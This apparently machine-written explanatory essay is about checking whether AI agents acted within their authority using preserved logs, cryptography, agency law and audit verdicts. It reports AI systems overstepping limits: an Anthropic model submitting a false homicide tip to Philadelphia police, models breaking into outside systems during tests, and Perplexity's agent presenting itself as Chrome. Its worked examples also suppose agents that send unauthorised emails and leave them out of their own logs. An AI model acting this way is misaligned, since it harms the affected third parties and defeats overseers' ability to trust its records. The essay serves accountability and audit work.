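# Checking After the Fact Whether an AI Agent Acted Within Its Authority, Without the Platform's Cooperation

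## The problem and the basic terms

When software built on an AI model buys goods, sends a message, deletes files or submits a form, someone may later dispute that it had permission to do so. A court, a regulator or an opposing party then has to reconstruct the event from records. The company that ran the software usually holds most of those records, and it has a stake in the outcome. An outsider checking the software's authority without the company's help must rely on preserved files alone. Many of the methods for doing this come from cryptography, while the law determines which records companies must keep and how courts treat them.

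### The Philadelphia tip

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, submitted a false tip through PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a site where the Philadelphia Police Department collects information about open homicide cases. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. According to the police statement in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the submission 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police on October 7. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

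Anthropic published its own account on October 9, in a report on several kinds of unintended behaviour. As ABC News quotes it, the model was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages" in an automated test. Its instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, entering personal data or sending anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions". The page contained no description of the perpetrator for a witness to match, according to the company's report as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

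The police did not know that anything had happened until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then searched the site's tip records and found the entry, which had been marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The model had left no name or contact details on the form, according to Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026), so the police had only a text, a time and a spam mark. Web servers also commonly log the internet address that a form came from, which might have led the police to a hosting company and then, with a subpoena, to Anthropic. But without Anthropic's disclosure they had no reason to trace the tip, because an anonymous tip in a spam folder looks much the same whether a prankster or a language model wrote it.

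Everything else came from Anthropic: that the author was a machine, which machine it was, whose test it was, and what the instructions allowed. If the company had kept quiet, or had deleted its transcripts in August, the entry would probably still be in the spam folder. Stan reports that White House officials afterwards said AI firms must notify affected parties, but this helps only after the firm itself has found the incident.

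### The parties

An *agent* is software, driven by an AI model, that takes actions through tools, accounts or other services. The model only produces output, mostly text. A surrounding program, the *harness*, runs the model, finds requests for actions in its output, such as clicking a button or calling a payment service, carries them out and returns the results to the model. The harness usually writes the log too, so a typical agent log is a record the operator's software makes of its own actions, and a court has to take that into account when weighing it as evidence.

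The *operator* is the person or company that runs the agent. The *principal* is the person or organisation the agent acts for, and the *receiving service* is the shop, bank, mail gateway or website it acts on. The *platform* is whoever holds the records and may not cooperate. It can be the operator, the company that provides the model, or the company that hosts the system.

In Philadelphia nearly all of these roles fell to Anthropic, which made the model, ran the test for its own purposes and kept the transcripts. The police site was the receiving service. Commercial products tend to divide the roles among several companies. A shopper may use a start-up's assistant, which calls a second company's model and runs on a third company's servers, so a dispute over one shirt can involve records at all three, at the shop and at the card issuer. This makes the evidence harder to collect, but it also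 means that a platform that wants to falsify the story has to contend with records kept by several parties with different interests.

### Four questions

An inquiry into a disputed action has to answer four questions, and good evidence on one of them can leave the others wide open.

The tip form had no name on it to show who acted. Even when a record includes an account name, that name only identifies a credential, which the account's human owner, the agent or an intruder could have used. The inquirer needs evidence that ties the action to one particular agent and to the operator who ran it.

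The ideal evidence of what was permitted is a *grant*, a recorded permission specifying who may do what, within which limits and until when. The closest thing to a grant in the Philadelphia case was the list of instructions, which the public knows from Anthropic's own quotation. To verify the quotation, an outsider would need the instruction file as it stood at 11:27 p.m. on July 18 and proof that nobody had edited it in the 81 days before the police heard of the matter. Even the exact wording would not settle what was permitted. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) has a category for cases where Claude submitted a sensitive form "when it should not have", but the instructions for this test did not forbid submitting forms.

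The Philadelphia evidence is strongest on the question of what was done, because both sides kept a record. Anthropic had the transcript of the run, and the police had the entry in their tip database. The two sides' records of an action can also show different things. Stan relays a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a US State Department form and that none were processed. A harness log of the 20 submissions would be accurate but would not show what happened to them afterward.

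Two properties of the records are easy to confuse. *Integrity* means that a record has not changed since someone wrote or sealed it. *Completeness* means that every relevant action is in the record. A log can have perfect integrity and still omit the action in dispute.

A complete search is hard even for a company examining its own files in good faith. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan, run by an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company found them in August while assembling files for METR, an outside evaluation group, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to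 about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

This is a serious effort, and the result is probably right. But an outsider who had received only the first 141,000 transcripts could not have noticed that any were missing, or told an oversight from a decision to withhold them. A follow-up letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar makes a related complaint. Based on the company's reply, the letter says the earliest incident occurred in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. It adds that Anthropic began its review two days after its competitor OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and that nothing in the reply suggests Anthropic's own systems would have caught the incidents.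 With the January case included, the longest time an incident went undetected is about seven months.

The remedy for missing entries is a record kept by an *independent writer*, a party outside the operator's control that records the agent's actions itself. The police website happened to be one, but it held only a single entry, which could not show what the agent did on other sites that night.

### Offline checking and three kinds of non-cooperation

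Many services let a customer enter a receipt number on a web page to check whether the receipt is valid. This works as long as the company still runs the server, is willing to answer and answers truthfully. *Offline verification* requires none of these conditions. The checker tests an *evidence bundle*, the set of files preserved for one action, using public keys that she already has reason to trust. "Offline" means that no step of the check depends on a reply from the platform, though her computer may be connected to the internet.

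In the first kind of non-cooperation, the platform no longer exists or has lost its data. For example, a start-up fails and its cloud account lapses, or a routine setting deletes logs after 30 days. Because nobody chose to hide anything, the absence of a record is weak evidence of what it contained. The outsider has to rely on copies that were stored elsewhere beforehand.

In the second kind, the platform still has the records but refuses access. It may have good reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or other customers' privacy. Anthropic left the affected organisations out of its October report, partly at their own request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. As a result, a reader cannot compare the company's account of a case with the receiving service's records unless the organisation comes forward, as the Philadelphia police did. A court can sometimes compel a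 refusing company to produce its files. But it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is withholding records or has lost them. In the litigation over a fatal Tesla crash, for example, the plaintiffs' side recovered data that the company had said it did not have.

In the third kind, the platform supplies altered records. This is the most dangerous kind for a careless checker, because the files she receives look fine. An operator in trouble might add the line "never submit forms" to the instructions afterward, which would shift the blame to the model's maker, or might delete a user's warning. It might also hand over a thousand genuine transcripts and leave out one. Cryptography can expose much of this, but only if someone outside the platform obtained the right piece of data before the alteration.

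### The cryptographic tools

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file. A hash function such as SHA-256 computes a 256-bit (32-byte) value from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same value, and even the smallest change gives a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Press copies of the Philadelphia tip differ. ABC News quotes the model as writing "during that same time period", while Bot Mutiny prints the sentence without "same". If the police had recorded the hash of the original entry in July, anyone could now hash the two versions, and at most one would match.

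A *digital signature* links a file to the holder of a key. The signer has two mathematically related numbers, a private key that she keeps secret and a *public key* that she gives out. She computes the signature from the file's hash and her private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches this exact file and was made with the private key. The check does not show who used the private key or whether the file's contents are true, so a platform can validly sign a falsified log. The public key also has to come from a trustworthy source. If the platform supplies the file, the signature and the public key, the check shows only that the three match.

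In a *hash chain*, every log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes entry 500 in a log of 1,000, its hash no longer matches the value stored in entry 501, which reveals the change. But whoever controls the whole log can recompute the remaining 500 entries in a fraction of a second and present a consistent chain. An outsider can detect this by holding a *checkpoint*, a signed summary of the log at one moment. For a hash chain, the hash of the latest entry is enough. Rewriting the chain changes that hash, so it no longer matches the outsider's copy.

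A *trusted timestamp* is signed evidence that a file existed by a certain time. The file's owner sends only its hash to a timestamping service, which adds the current time and signs the two together. The file may be much older than the timestamp, and its contents may be false. If Anthropic had obtained a timestamp for its test instructions on July 17, it could now prove that it did not write them after the fact. It would need further evidence to prove that the agent ran under those instructions.

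Chains are slow to check because connecting an old entry to the latest checkpoint means working through every entry in between. A *Merkle tree*, which the computer scientist Ralph Merkle devised in the 1970s, shortens the work by hashing in pairs. For a log with four entries, A, B, C and D, the log's keeper computes the hashes H(A), H(B), H(C) and H(D). The keeper then hashes the first two values together and the last two together, and hashes those two results into a single value, the root. To prove that C belongs to the log, the keeper hands over C and two other values, H(D) and the combined hash of A and B. The checker hashes C, hashes the result together with H(D), hashes that together with the combined hash of A and B, and compares the outcome with the root in a checkpoint she trusts. She doesn't need to see A, B or D, which may concern other people's business.

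Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. Proving that an entry belongs to a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries therefore takes 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they total 640 bytes, whereas a list of every entry's hash would take about 33 megabytes. For a tree over all 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's wider search, the proof would be 29 hashes long.

A *transparency log* is a public record built on such a tree. Its keeper only adds entries, never changing or removing them, and publishes signed checkpoints as the log grows. Outsiders can ask for proof that the log contains an entry and that a later checkpoint extends an earlier one without altering anything before it. The best-known examples are the public logs of the certificates that identify websites to browsers. A dishonest keeper could still show different versions of a log to different people, so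 outsiders have to compare the checkpoints they receive. The tree also covers only what somebody submitted to it. If a harness never recorded that it had sent a form to a police website, every proof from its log would still be valid.

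## What it means for an agent to act within its authority

A complete, unaltered log can show exactly what an agent did without showing whether it had permission. Permission has three layers. The principal grants it through instructions and settings, the receiving service grants it through its terms and access controls, and the law limits what either can permit.

Suppose a shopper tells her assistant to buy a toaster for under $100 from an online shop whose terms ban automated purchases. If the assistant buys one for $80, it follows her instructions but breaks the shop's rules. If the shop allows automated purchases and the assistant spends $140, it follows the shop's rules but exceeds her limit. In the Philadelphia case, the doubt is about the legal layer. Anthropic's instructions did not rule out submitting forms, and the police site accepted anonymous tips, but in many places it is an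 offence to knowingly give the police false information. It is doubtful that anyone did so knowingly, since Anthropic found the tip only afterwards.

The layers also differ in what evidence a checker can get. The law is the only one she can always read. The shop publishes its terms but can change them, so she needs a copy from the day of the purchase. The principal's instructions usually sit in the operator's files, which an outsider may never see.

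### Authority in agency law

Agency law is the rules on when one person, the agent, can legally bind another, the principal. Courts developed it for employees, brokers and other human representatives. American courts often rely on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of these rules published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a group of judges, lawyers and scholars.

*Actual authority* is what the principal's words and conduct give the agent reason to believe he may do. It includes what the principal only implied. It also includes acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", according to the Restatement, which Wu quotes in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, a commentary in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's online Digest. For example, someone sent to buy a toaster can presumably pay for delivery, but buying an extended warranty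 is harder to justify.

*Apparent authority* arises, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, when the principal's words or conduct lead a third party reasonably to think that the agent has authority. A company that gives someone the title of purchasing manager may have to honour his orders even if it privately told him to buy nothing. An agent cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have it, because the third party's belief has to rest on something the principal said or did.

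*Ratification* is a principal's acceptance of an unauthorised act after it happens, and it puts her in the same position as if she had approved the act beforehand. She can accept it by her conduct, for example by keeping and using the $140 toaster. She generally has to know the important facts first, and she can't accept only the parts of a bargain she likes.

An investigator therefore needs different records for each doctrine. For actual authority, she needs the messages between principal and agent. For apparent authority, she needs records of what the shop saw, which the shop may provide even if the platform refuses to help. Ratification depends on what the principal knew and did later, so an evidence bundle sealed at the moment of purchase cannot establish whether the principal ratified the purchase.

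### Whose act a program's act is

These rules assume that the agent is a person. The Restatement classifies computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", because a program cannot legally hold rights or owe obligations. An AI agent is therefore not an agent in the legal sense. The company that supplies it can be, and Wu argues that this company, rather than its code, can hold delegated authority and exceed it.

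The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, covers contracts made by programs. Under UETA, an electronic record is legally attributable to the person whose act produced it, and the official commentary treats the acts of a person's program as that person's own. A party can prove attribution in any manner, including by showing how reliably a security procedure identifies the sender. Two programs can also form a contract without any human reviewing what they did.

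The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule. It defines an "electronic agent" to include a program "used independently to initiate an action" without human review at the time. Baker McKenzie considers this definition broad enough for modern AI agents. A contract isn't invalid merely because such a program made it, as long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act leaves courts to decide when an action is attributable.

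Between the shopper and the shop, the $140 toaster is probably hers, because her own program ordered it through her account. UETA lets an individual undo certain mistakes she makes when dealing with the other side's program, if that program gave her no chance to correct them. But the drafters had in mind someone who types 100 instead of 10, and the rule does not clearly cover a mistake by her own assistant. She may still have a claim against the assistant's maker. Her actual instructions matter a great deal in that dispute, because attributing the purchase to her does not establish that she permitted it.

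California lawmakers have also declined to treat the software as the responsible party. According to Baker McKenzie, a state law bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still contest causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

*From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) reports that both Houses of Australia's Parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on August 20, 2026. The committee tabled its final report on November 24. According to *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (Neely, 2026), Recommendation 22 calls for legal frameworks that can hold people or companies accountable when agents carry out tasks for which those people or companies would otherwise be responsible. The recommendation is advice to the government and does not itself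 change the law. It also addresses who must answer for an act, which is separate from whether the act was authorised, since a company may have to answer precisely because its agent went beyond its instructions. Neely concludes that a company is left to deal with the quality of its own records, because the agent will never be the defendant.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

An American lawsuit has tested what happens when a user allows an agent to act on a site but the site objects. In July 2025 Perplexity, an AI start-up, released Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon.com, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them from her computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. It can do this while she is logged in to her Amazon account.

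Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Browsers usually identify themselves with a *user-agent string*, a line of text sent with each request. Perplexity's Comet browser sent the same string as Google Chrome, according to Amazon's complaint as quoted in PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026). Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September 2025, sent a formal demand to stop on October 31 and sued on November 4.

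The suit rests on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law that prohibits intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", and on a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, an order meant to hold until trial, barring Comet's agent from password-protected parts of Amazon's site. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon".

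Her main precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power ran a site that combined a user's contacts from several social networks, and it kept sending messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. The judges compared Power to a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank. Once the bank bans him, the friend's permission is not enough to let him back in. By this reasoning, an agent needs the consent of both the user and the site.

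The injunction never took effect, because Chesney paused it for a week and the Ninth Circuit then extended the pause. At the June hearing, Eric Tung, one of the appeal judges, made the same comparison. He suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", as quoted on Stockopedia, and that Perplexity would then be the one entering Amazon's computers.

On August 4 the three judges nevertheless threw out the injunction. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote for the panel that the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The access therefore had to be either the user's or Perplexity's. The panel held that the user accessed Amazon, because only the browser on the user's machine exchanged data with Amazon's servers. Receiving screenshots and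 sending back instructions did not by themselves count as access by Perplexity.

The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Smith noted that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access.

The judges decided that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, so they did not need to decide whether Amazon's refusal outweighed the user's permission. They also left open whether Perplexity could be liable under tort law, and whether a provider with more control over its agent would count as accessing the site. Smith added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. A purchase through Comet can therefore breach Amazon's terms even if the user wanted it and it was probably not hacking by Perplexity.

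Amazon asked for a rehearing by a larger group of the court's judges (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review*, 2026). On September 10 the court rejected the company's latest attempt and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). That ruling returned the case to the district court. Because it concerned only a preliminary injunction, Amazon can still try to prove its claims there with fuller evidence.

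The user-agent string also matters for later verification. If Comet identified itself as Chrome, Amazon's ordinary web logs would show a purchase by the Assistant as one the customer made herself. A shop's records can therefore be wrong about who or what was shopping, even when the shop writes them independently. Amazon's engineers analysed network traffic and browser data to build a "digital fingerprint" of the agent, according to a passage from Amazon's appeal brief that Wu quotes.

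### A presumption of authorisation

Wu agrees with the result in the Ninth Circuit but not with the reasoning, which depends on where the software runs. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, runs on its own virtual computer rather than in the user's browser. Under that reasoning, if it bought the same toaster on the same instruction, the access might count as the provider's instead of the user's.

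Wu argues that courts should presume that an agent's provider shares the user's authorisation as long as the agent is carrying out the user's task. The site could rebut this presumption by showing that a particular access served the provider's own ends, for instance that the provider used a shopper's login to collect prices for its own database.

Part of the argument comes from agency law, which extends an account holder's rights to those who act for her, within the limits of the task. Wu also draws on *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision about a police sergeant who took money to look up a licence plate. The Court held that he had not violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database, even though department policy forbade using it for that purpose. Wu sees Amazon's objection to Comet as a similar restriction, since it concerns how the customer enters her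 account rather than whether she may. And whether someone has committed a federal crime should not depend on which machine a program runs from, which the user usually can't see.

The best reply is that a user can lend only the permission she has. The sergeant in *Van Buren* had his own right to use the database, whereas Perplexity is a separate company that Amazon had told to stay out. The Supreme Court left open whether contracts and policies, and not only technical barriers, can make access unauthorized. Sites also have reasons to refuse agents other than protecting their advertising. McCarthy, in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, calls Chesney's order "a shockingly poor effort" but accepts that platforms have a real interest in preventing fraud and in knowing whether software is moving through customers' accounts. McCarthy wants courts to protect "disclosed, user-directed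 software", and Amazon's complaint is that Comet was not disclosed.

Under Wu's rule, the site must also prove that the provider departed from an instruction the site never saw. Wu acknowledges this and answers that the site's own servers receive the provider's requests, and that discovery, the exchange of evidence that courts can order before trial, can supply the rest. This answer works only if the provider kept its records and hands them over. Without them, the site has a list of page requests that may fit a shopper comparing toasters just as well as a company collecting prices.

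The presumption still seems sensible as a reading of a criminal statute, since doubt should favour the accused and Amazon can close accounts or sue over breaches of its terms. It would work badly as a general test of authority, because it applies to an agent that is carrying out its user's task, and in many disputes the user denies that the agent was doing so.

### Technical permission and legal authority

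Software usually checks permission with credentials. An *access token*, for example, is a string of characters that a service issues to a program and the program sends with each request. The service checks that the token is valid and covers that type of request. A log entry with a valid token is good evidence that the service allowed the action, but much weaker evidence that the principal wanted it.

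Tokens often allow more than the task requires. A user who wants her email sorted may have to approve a token that also allows deletion. If the assistant then deletes a year of messages, every request carries a valid token even though she only asked for sorting. Narrower limits help. Neely describes a demonstration of ServiceNow's AI Passport, which enforces limits outside the model. The agent could process refunds under $25, so the system allowed an $18 refund and blocked a $40 one. But a limit on the amount alone would also allow an $18 refund to someone who had never bought anything, or two $20 refunds for the same order.

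Legal authority can also exist without a working credential. Suppose a company tells a supplier that the company's purchasing software may order up to $5,000 of goods, then later cancels the software's token and forgets to tell the supplier. The software places a $3,000 order by email, without the token. The supplier had good reason to believe the order was authorised, so the company will probably have to pay.

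An instruction may be ambiguous even if it is perfectly preserved. In McCarthy's example, a user tells a shopping agent to find a toaster for under $100 with at least 1,000 reviews and a rating of 4.7 or higher, and to buy it if one option is "clearly superior". Otherwise the agent should put the best one in the cart and wait for her. An outsider with a saved copy of the product page can check the reviews, the rating and the price, but it is unclear whether the $100 limit includes sales tax, which could take a $96 toaster over it. The user also left the agent to judge whether one option was clearly superior, and the agent's authority to buy depends on that judgement.

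A signed mandate can settle the wording of such an instruction, but it does not make "clearly superior" more precise. With a human agent, a court would ask how a reasonable person in the agent's position would have understood the words, given the agent's earlier dealings with the principal. It is not obvious how to apply this test to a language model, which may buy the toaster on one run and leave it in the cart on the next.

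## Testing a claim about authority: supported, contradicted or undecidable

Logs cannot settle whether one toaster was "clearly superior" to the others, but many other claims about an agent's authority are precise enough to check against records, or become so once rewritten. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) sets out a method for this and proves, under stated assumptions, when records can never support such a claim. In the paper's example, a firm uses an agent to summarise documents and email them, and states that "a person approves every external email".

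### What a claim must fix beforehand

This statement is too loose to check. It leaves open what counts as approval, which months it covers and whose records would prove it. If the firm can settle these points after an auditor has found an unapproved email, it can always reply that a click in a chat window was enough, or that the rule came into force a week later. Zhao therefore calls a claim *auditable* only if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

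- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period covered
- the records required, which the checker must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
- the decision rule, which determines the verdict that follows from the records

"Our agent is safe" fails this test whatever the logs contain. The firm's statement can pass if it is rewritten. In Zhao's version, the claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met policy P-7, version 3. P-7 requires each such email to fall within a grant that names the recipient and the hash of the attachment. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email is sent, and a grant the agent obtains for itself does not count. The claim relies on the agent's own log, the log of the *authorization server*, which issues the grants, and the delivery log of the mail gateway, which every external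 email must pass through.

The rewritten claim is narrower than the original. It leaves out emails without attachments, and it lets a person approve several documents for one recipient in a single step. A customer who reads "a person approves every external email" probably expects something stricter, so rewriting the claim is useful even if nobody audits it.

The definition adapts the conditions under which auditors accept work. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of past financial statements, requires a practitioner to establish beforehand that the criteria are suitable and that she can expect to obtain the evidence. If the client restricts her work so much that she expects to reach no conclusion, she must decline the job unless the law obliges her to take it. A court, however, must decide a dispute with whatever records survive.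 Zhao's four requirements are therefore most useful to people who can insist on them before the agent starts work, such as a customer negotiating a contract.

### The three verdicts

A claim that every action in scope met the policy is *contradicted* if the records show that an authenticated action in scope violated it. If the violation is that something was missing, such as a grant, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is *supported* if evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each action complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the checker must name the missing record.

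An earlier framework for judging single actions has a verdict similar to "undecidable". *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) showed that omitting one required field from a log's format can make a whole class of policies uncheckable, however many events the log contains. For example, a log of a million emails without their recipients cannot show whether any went to the wrong person.

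Computer scientists were working on this problem well before today's AI agents. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) treats each fact in a hospital's log as true, false or unknown. Its algorithm checks as much of a privacy policy as the log allows and returns the rest as a "residual policy", to be checked when more information arrives. Some of the residual policy needs a human to judge it, because US health privacy rules depend on matters such as whether a hospital believed a death was suspicious. The researchers estimated that software could settle every condition in 17 of the 84 clauses on sending health information. Whether one toaster was "clearly superior" would also stay in the residual policy. *Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (Chesani, De Masellis and colleagues, 2016) similarly splits compliance into "strong"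 and "conditional" to allow for gaps in business records.

### The March emails

Zhao works through the claim about March in five states of evidence, labelled A to E. Zhao constructed the records for teaching and ran no agent, so the case cannot show how often real records would settle such a claim.

In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step but lets the agent email any address, even though the agent's task involves only one outside lawyer. The auditor can use the configuration to judge whether the firm gave the agent too much power. But a configuration does not record emails, so the claim about March is undecidable.

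In State B, the auditor has all three logs for an email of March 4, labelled tx-19. The agent's log refers to a grant. The authorization server's log shows that the account of a user called Alvarez approved this grant at 10:02:11, for the same recipient and attachment hash. The gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15, and the hash it computed for the attachment matches. This email complied with P-7. To support the whole claim, the auditor would need the same match for every other delivery in March.

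State C concerns tx-23, an email with an attachment that went to a press address on March 6. The agent's log contains a confirmation from Alvarez's account in the chat interface but no reference to a grant. The gateway delivered the email, and the hashes match. The server's log is complete for the period in which anyone could have issued a grant, and it contains none that covers this email. The email therefore violated P-7, which contradicts the claim about March regardless of the other emails.

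Alvarez may well have wanted to send the email, but P-7 requires a grant, and under a draft Internet Engineering Task Force standard that Zhao cites, confirmations of this kind "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The result might differ under agency law, where the click could count as actual authority if Alvarez really made it and had the power to approve such emails. The verdict shows that the firm's claim about its approvals is false. It does not decide whether the firm has to answer for the email or can blame someone else.

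In State D, the agent's log entry for an email labelled tx-31 lists no grant and lacks the correlation identifier, a label that would link it to entries in other logs. The firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. A grant may have existed and disappeared with that log, so the verdict for this email is undecidable. Zhao treats the loss as a separate finding about the firm's record-keeping.

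In State E, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and every check on it succeeds. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway's log shows four from the agent's account. The server holds no grant for the fourth. The agent may have sent it by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or an employee may have used the same account. If an employee sent it, the email is outside the claim. The verdict for this email is undecidable until another record, such as a gateway entry identifying the program that connected, shows who sent it.

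### Why identical records force the same verdict

Zhao proves several results about these verdicts in a simple model. The audited party is the agent together with the team that runs it. It writes its own records, and it may omit actions it took but never records actions it did not take. Independent writers, such as the gateway and the authorization server, accurately record what passes through them, and the audited party cannot control them or alter or forge their records. If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the approval came from the account's holder.

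A *world* is a possible history of the period, including its records, that fits these assumptions. A decision rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

The basic lemma is that if two possible worlds have identical records, but the claim is true in one and false in the other, a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both. The rule uses only the records, so it must give the same verdict in both worlds. "Supported" would be wrong where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong where it is true.

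Suppose the press email had never existed and every email except the fourth had a valid grant. The fourth email in State E then gives such a pair of worlds. In one, a paralegal sent it from the shared account, and the claim about the agent is true. In the other, the agent sent it without a grant, and the claim is false. The three logs are the same in both worlds, so no further study of them could determine whether the claim is true.

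Soundness only rules out wrong verdicts, so a rule that always returned "undecidable" would be sound but useless. A checker who returns "undecidable" should therefore be able to describe two histories consistent with the records, one in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. An opponent can challenge the verdict by showing that one of these histories conflicts with the evidence.

The main positive result is that one exception is enough to contradict a claim. Suppose the policy requires a grant for every action, the records include an action in scope, and the complete grant log has no grant for it. The action must have happened, because independent writers are accurate and the audited party never invents actions. No grant for it can exist, because the log would contain it. The claim is therefore false in every world that fits the records.

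### What support requires

Three corollaries set out when a sound rule can never return "supported".

The corollary on coverage applies when the agent could have committed one more violation without changing any of the independent records that the rule uses. This is always the case when the rule uses only the audited party's own records. If the claim is already false, "supported" is wrong. If it is true, the records would have been the same had the agent also sent an unauthorised email and left it out of its log. The claim would then be false, so by the lemma the verdict must be "undecidable".

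The corollary on authorization covers policies under which a person must approve each action and its details. If the independent records do not show such an approval for even one action, a sound rule cannot return "supported". The proof uses a twin world in which nobody gave that approval. The independent records are the same in both worlds because they never showed the approval, and the agent's log can still contain a confirmation. The corollary also applies if the server recorded that Alvarez approved "an email" but left out the recipient, because Alvarez might have approved an email to someone else.

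Tamper-proofing measures such as signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints cover only the entries that the audited party submitted, so they cannot show that the record is complete.

Refuting a claim therefore takes much less evidence than supporting it. If a firm claims that all of its agent's 10,000 emails had grants, a checker can refute the claim with one email that has no match in a complete grant log. To support the claim, the checker would have to match all 10,000 emails to grants and also show that the agent sent no others. When the forbidden act is visible, such as an email to a banned address, the checker can refute the claim without a complete grant log.

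For example, an outsider who had only the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched could not return "supported" for the claim that there were no further incidents of similar severity, because Anthropic wrote and selected every transcript. But a single record from an affected organisation could contradict that claim.

The corollaries give only necessary conditions, so meeting them may still leave gaps. In the March case, every external email passes through the gateway, but if the agent also has a web browser, it might upload the same document to a file-sharing site. The claim about emails would still be true, even though the client's document had leaked.

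Most disputes are about one action, and the checker can find that tx-19 complied without knowing what else the agent did in March. But some permissions depend on the agent's other actions. If a grant allows $500 of purchases a month, a $100 order is within it only if the agent had already spent no more than $400 that month. An earlier, unrecorded $450 order would change the answer, so the checker needs a complete record of the month's earlier spending even though only one order is in dispute.

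### Occurrence and completeness in financial audit

Financial auditors have long worked with records that the audited party writes about itself. The PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US listed companies, separates *occurrence* from *completeness* in its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*. The accountancy body ACCA defines occurrence as whether the recorded transactions took place, and completeness as whether the books contain every transaction they should.

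The tests for these two properties run in opposite directions. An auditor tests occurrence by picking an entry in the books and looking for outside evidence of it, such as a delivery note for a recorded sale. She tests completeness by starting with outside evidence and looking for the matching entry. In State E, she would confirm three emails and find nothing wrong if she worked only from the agent's log to the gateway's log. She would find the fourth email only by working from the gateway's log back to the agent's.

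The three verdicts also have rough counterparts among audit opinions. A clean opinion corresponds to "supported". An *adverse opinion* corresponds to "contradicted". According to PCAOB's *AS 3105*, it means the auditor finds that the accounts do not fairly present the company's finances. A *disclaimer of opinion* corresponds to "undecidable", because the auditor declines to express a view, for instance when she could not get enough evidence.

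But Zhao's "supported" is much stricter than a clean opinion. Auditors examine samples and tolerate errors too small to matter, while a single unapproved email refutes a claim that every email was approved. A clean opinion also rests on *reasonable assurance*, which means the auditor has reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. The lemma doesn't depend on how likely each world is, so even a far-fetched history can keep a claim from being supported. This is a good standard for a firm that advertises complete, tamper-proof logs, but it is too strict for deciding what probably happened.

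### How well the assumptions hold

In the March case, the independent writers all belong to the firm. Its identity team exports the server's log, and its IT department exports the gateway's. "Independent" means only that these teams are separate from the one that runs the agent. That may be enough for an internal check on a careless team. But one executive could tell both departments to change their files, so an outsider in a dispute with the firm would be better off with records from writers outside it.

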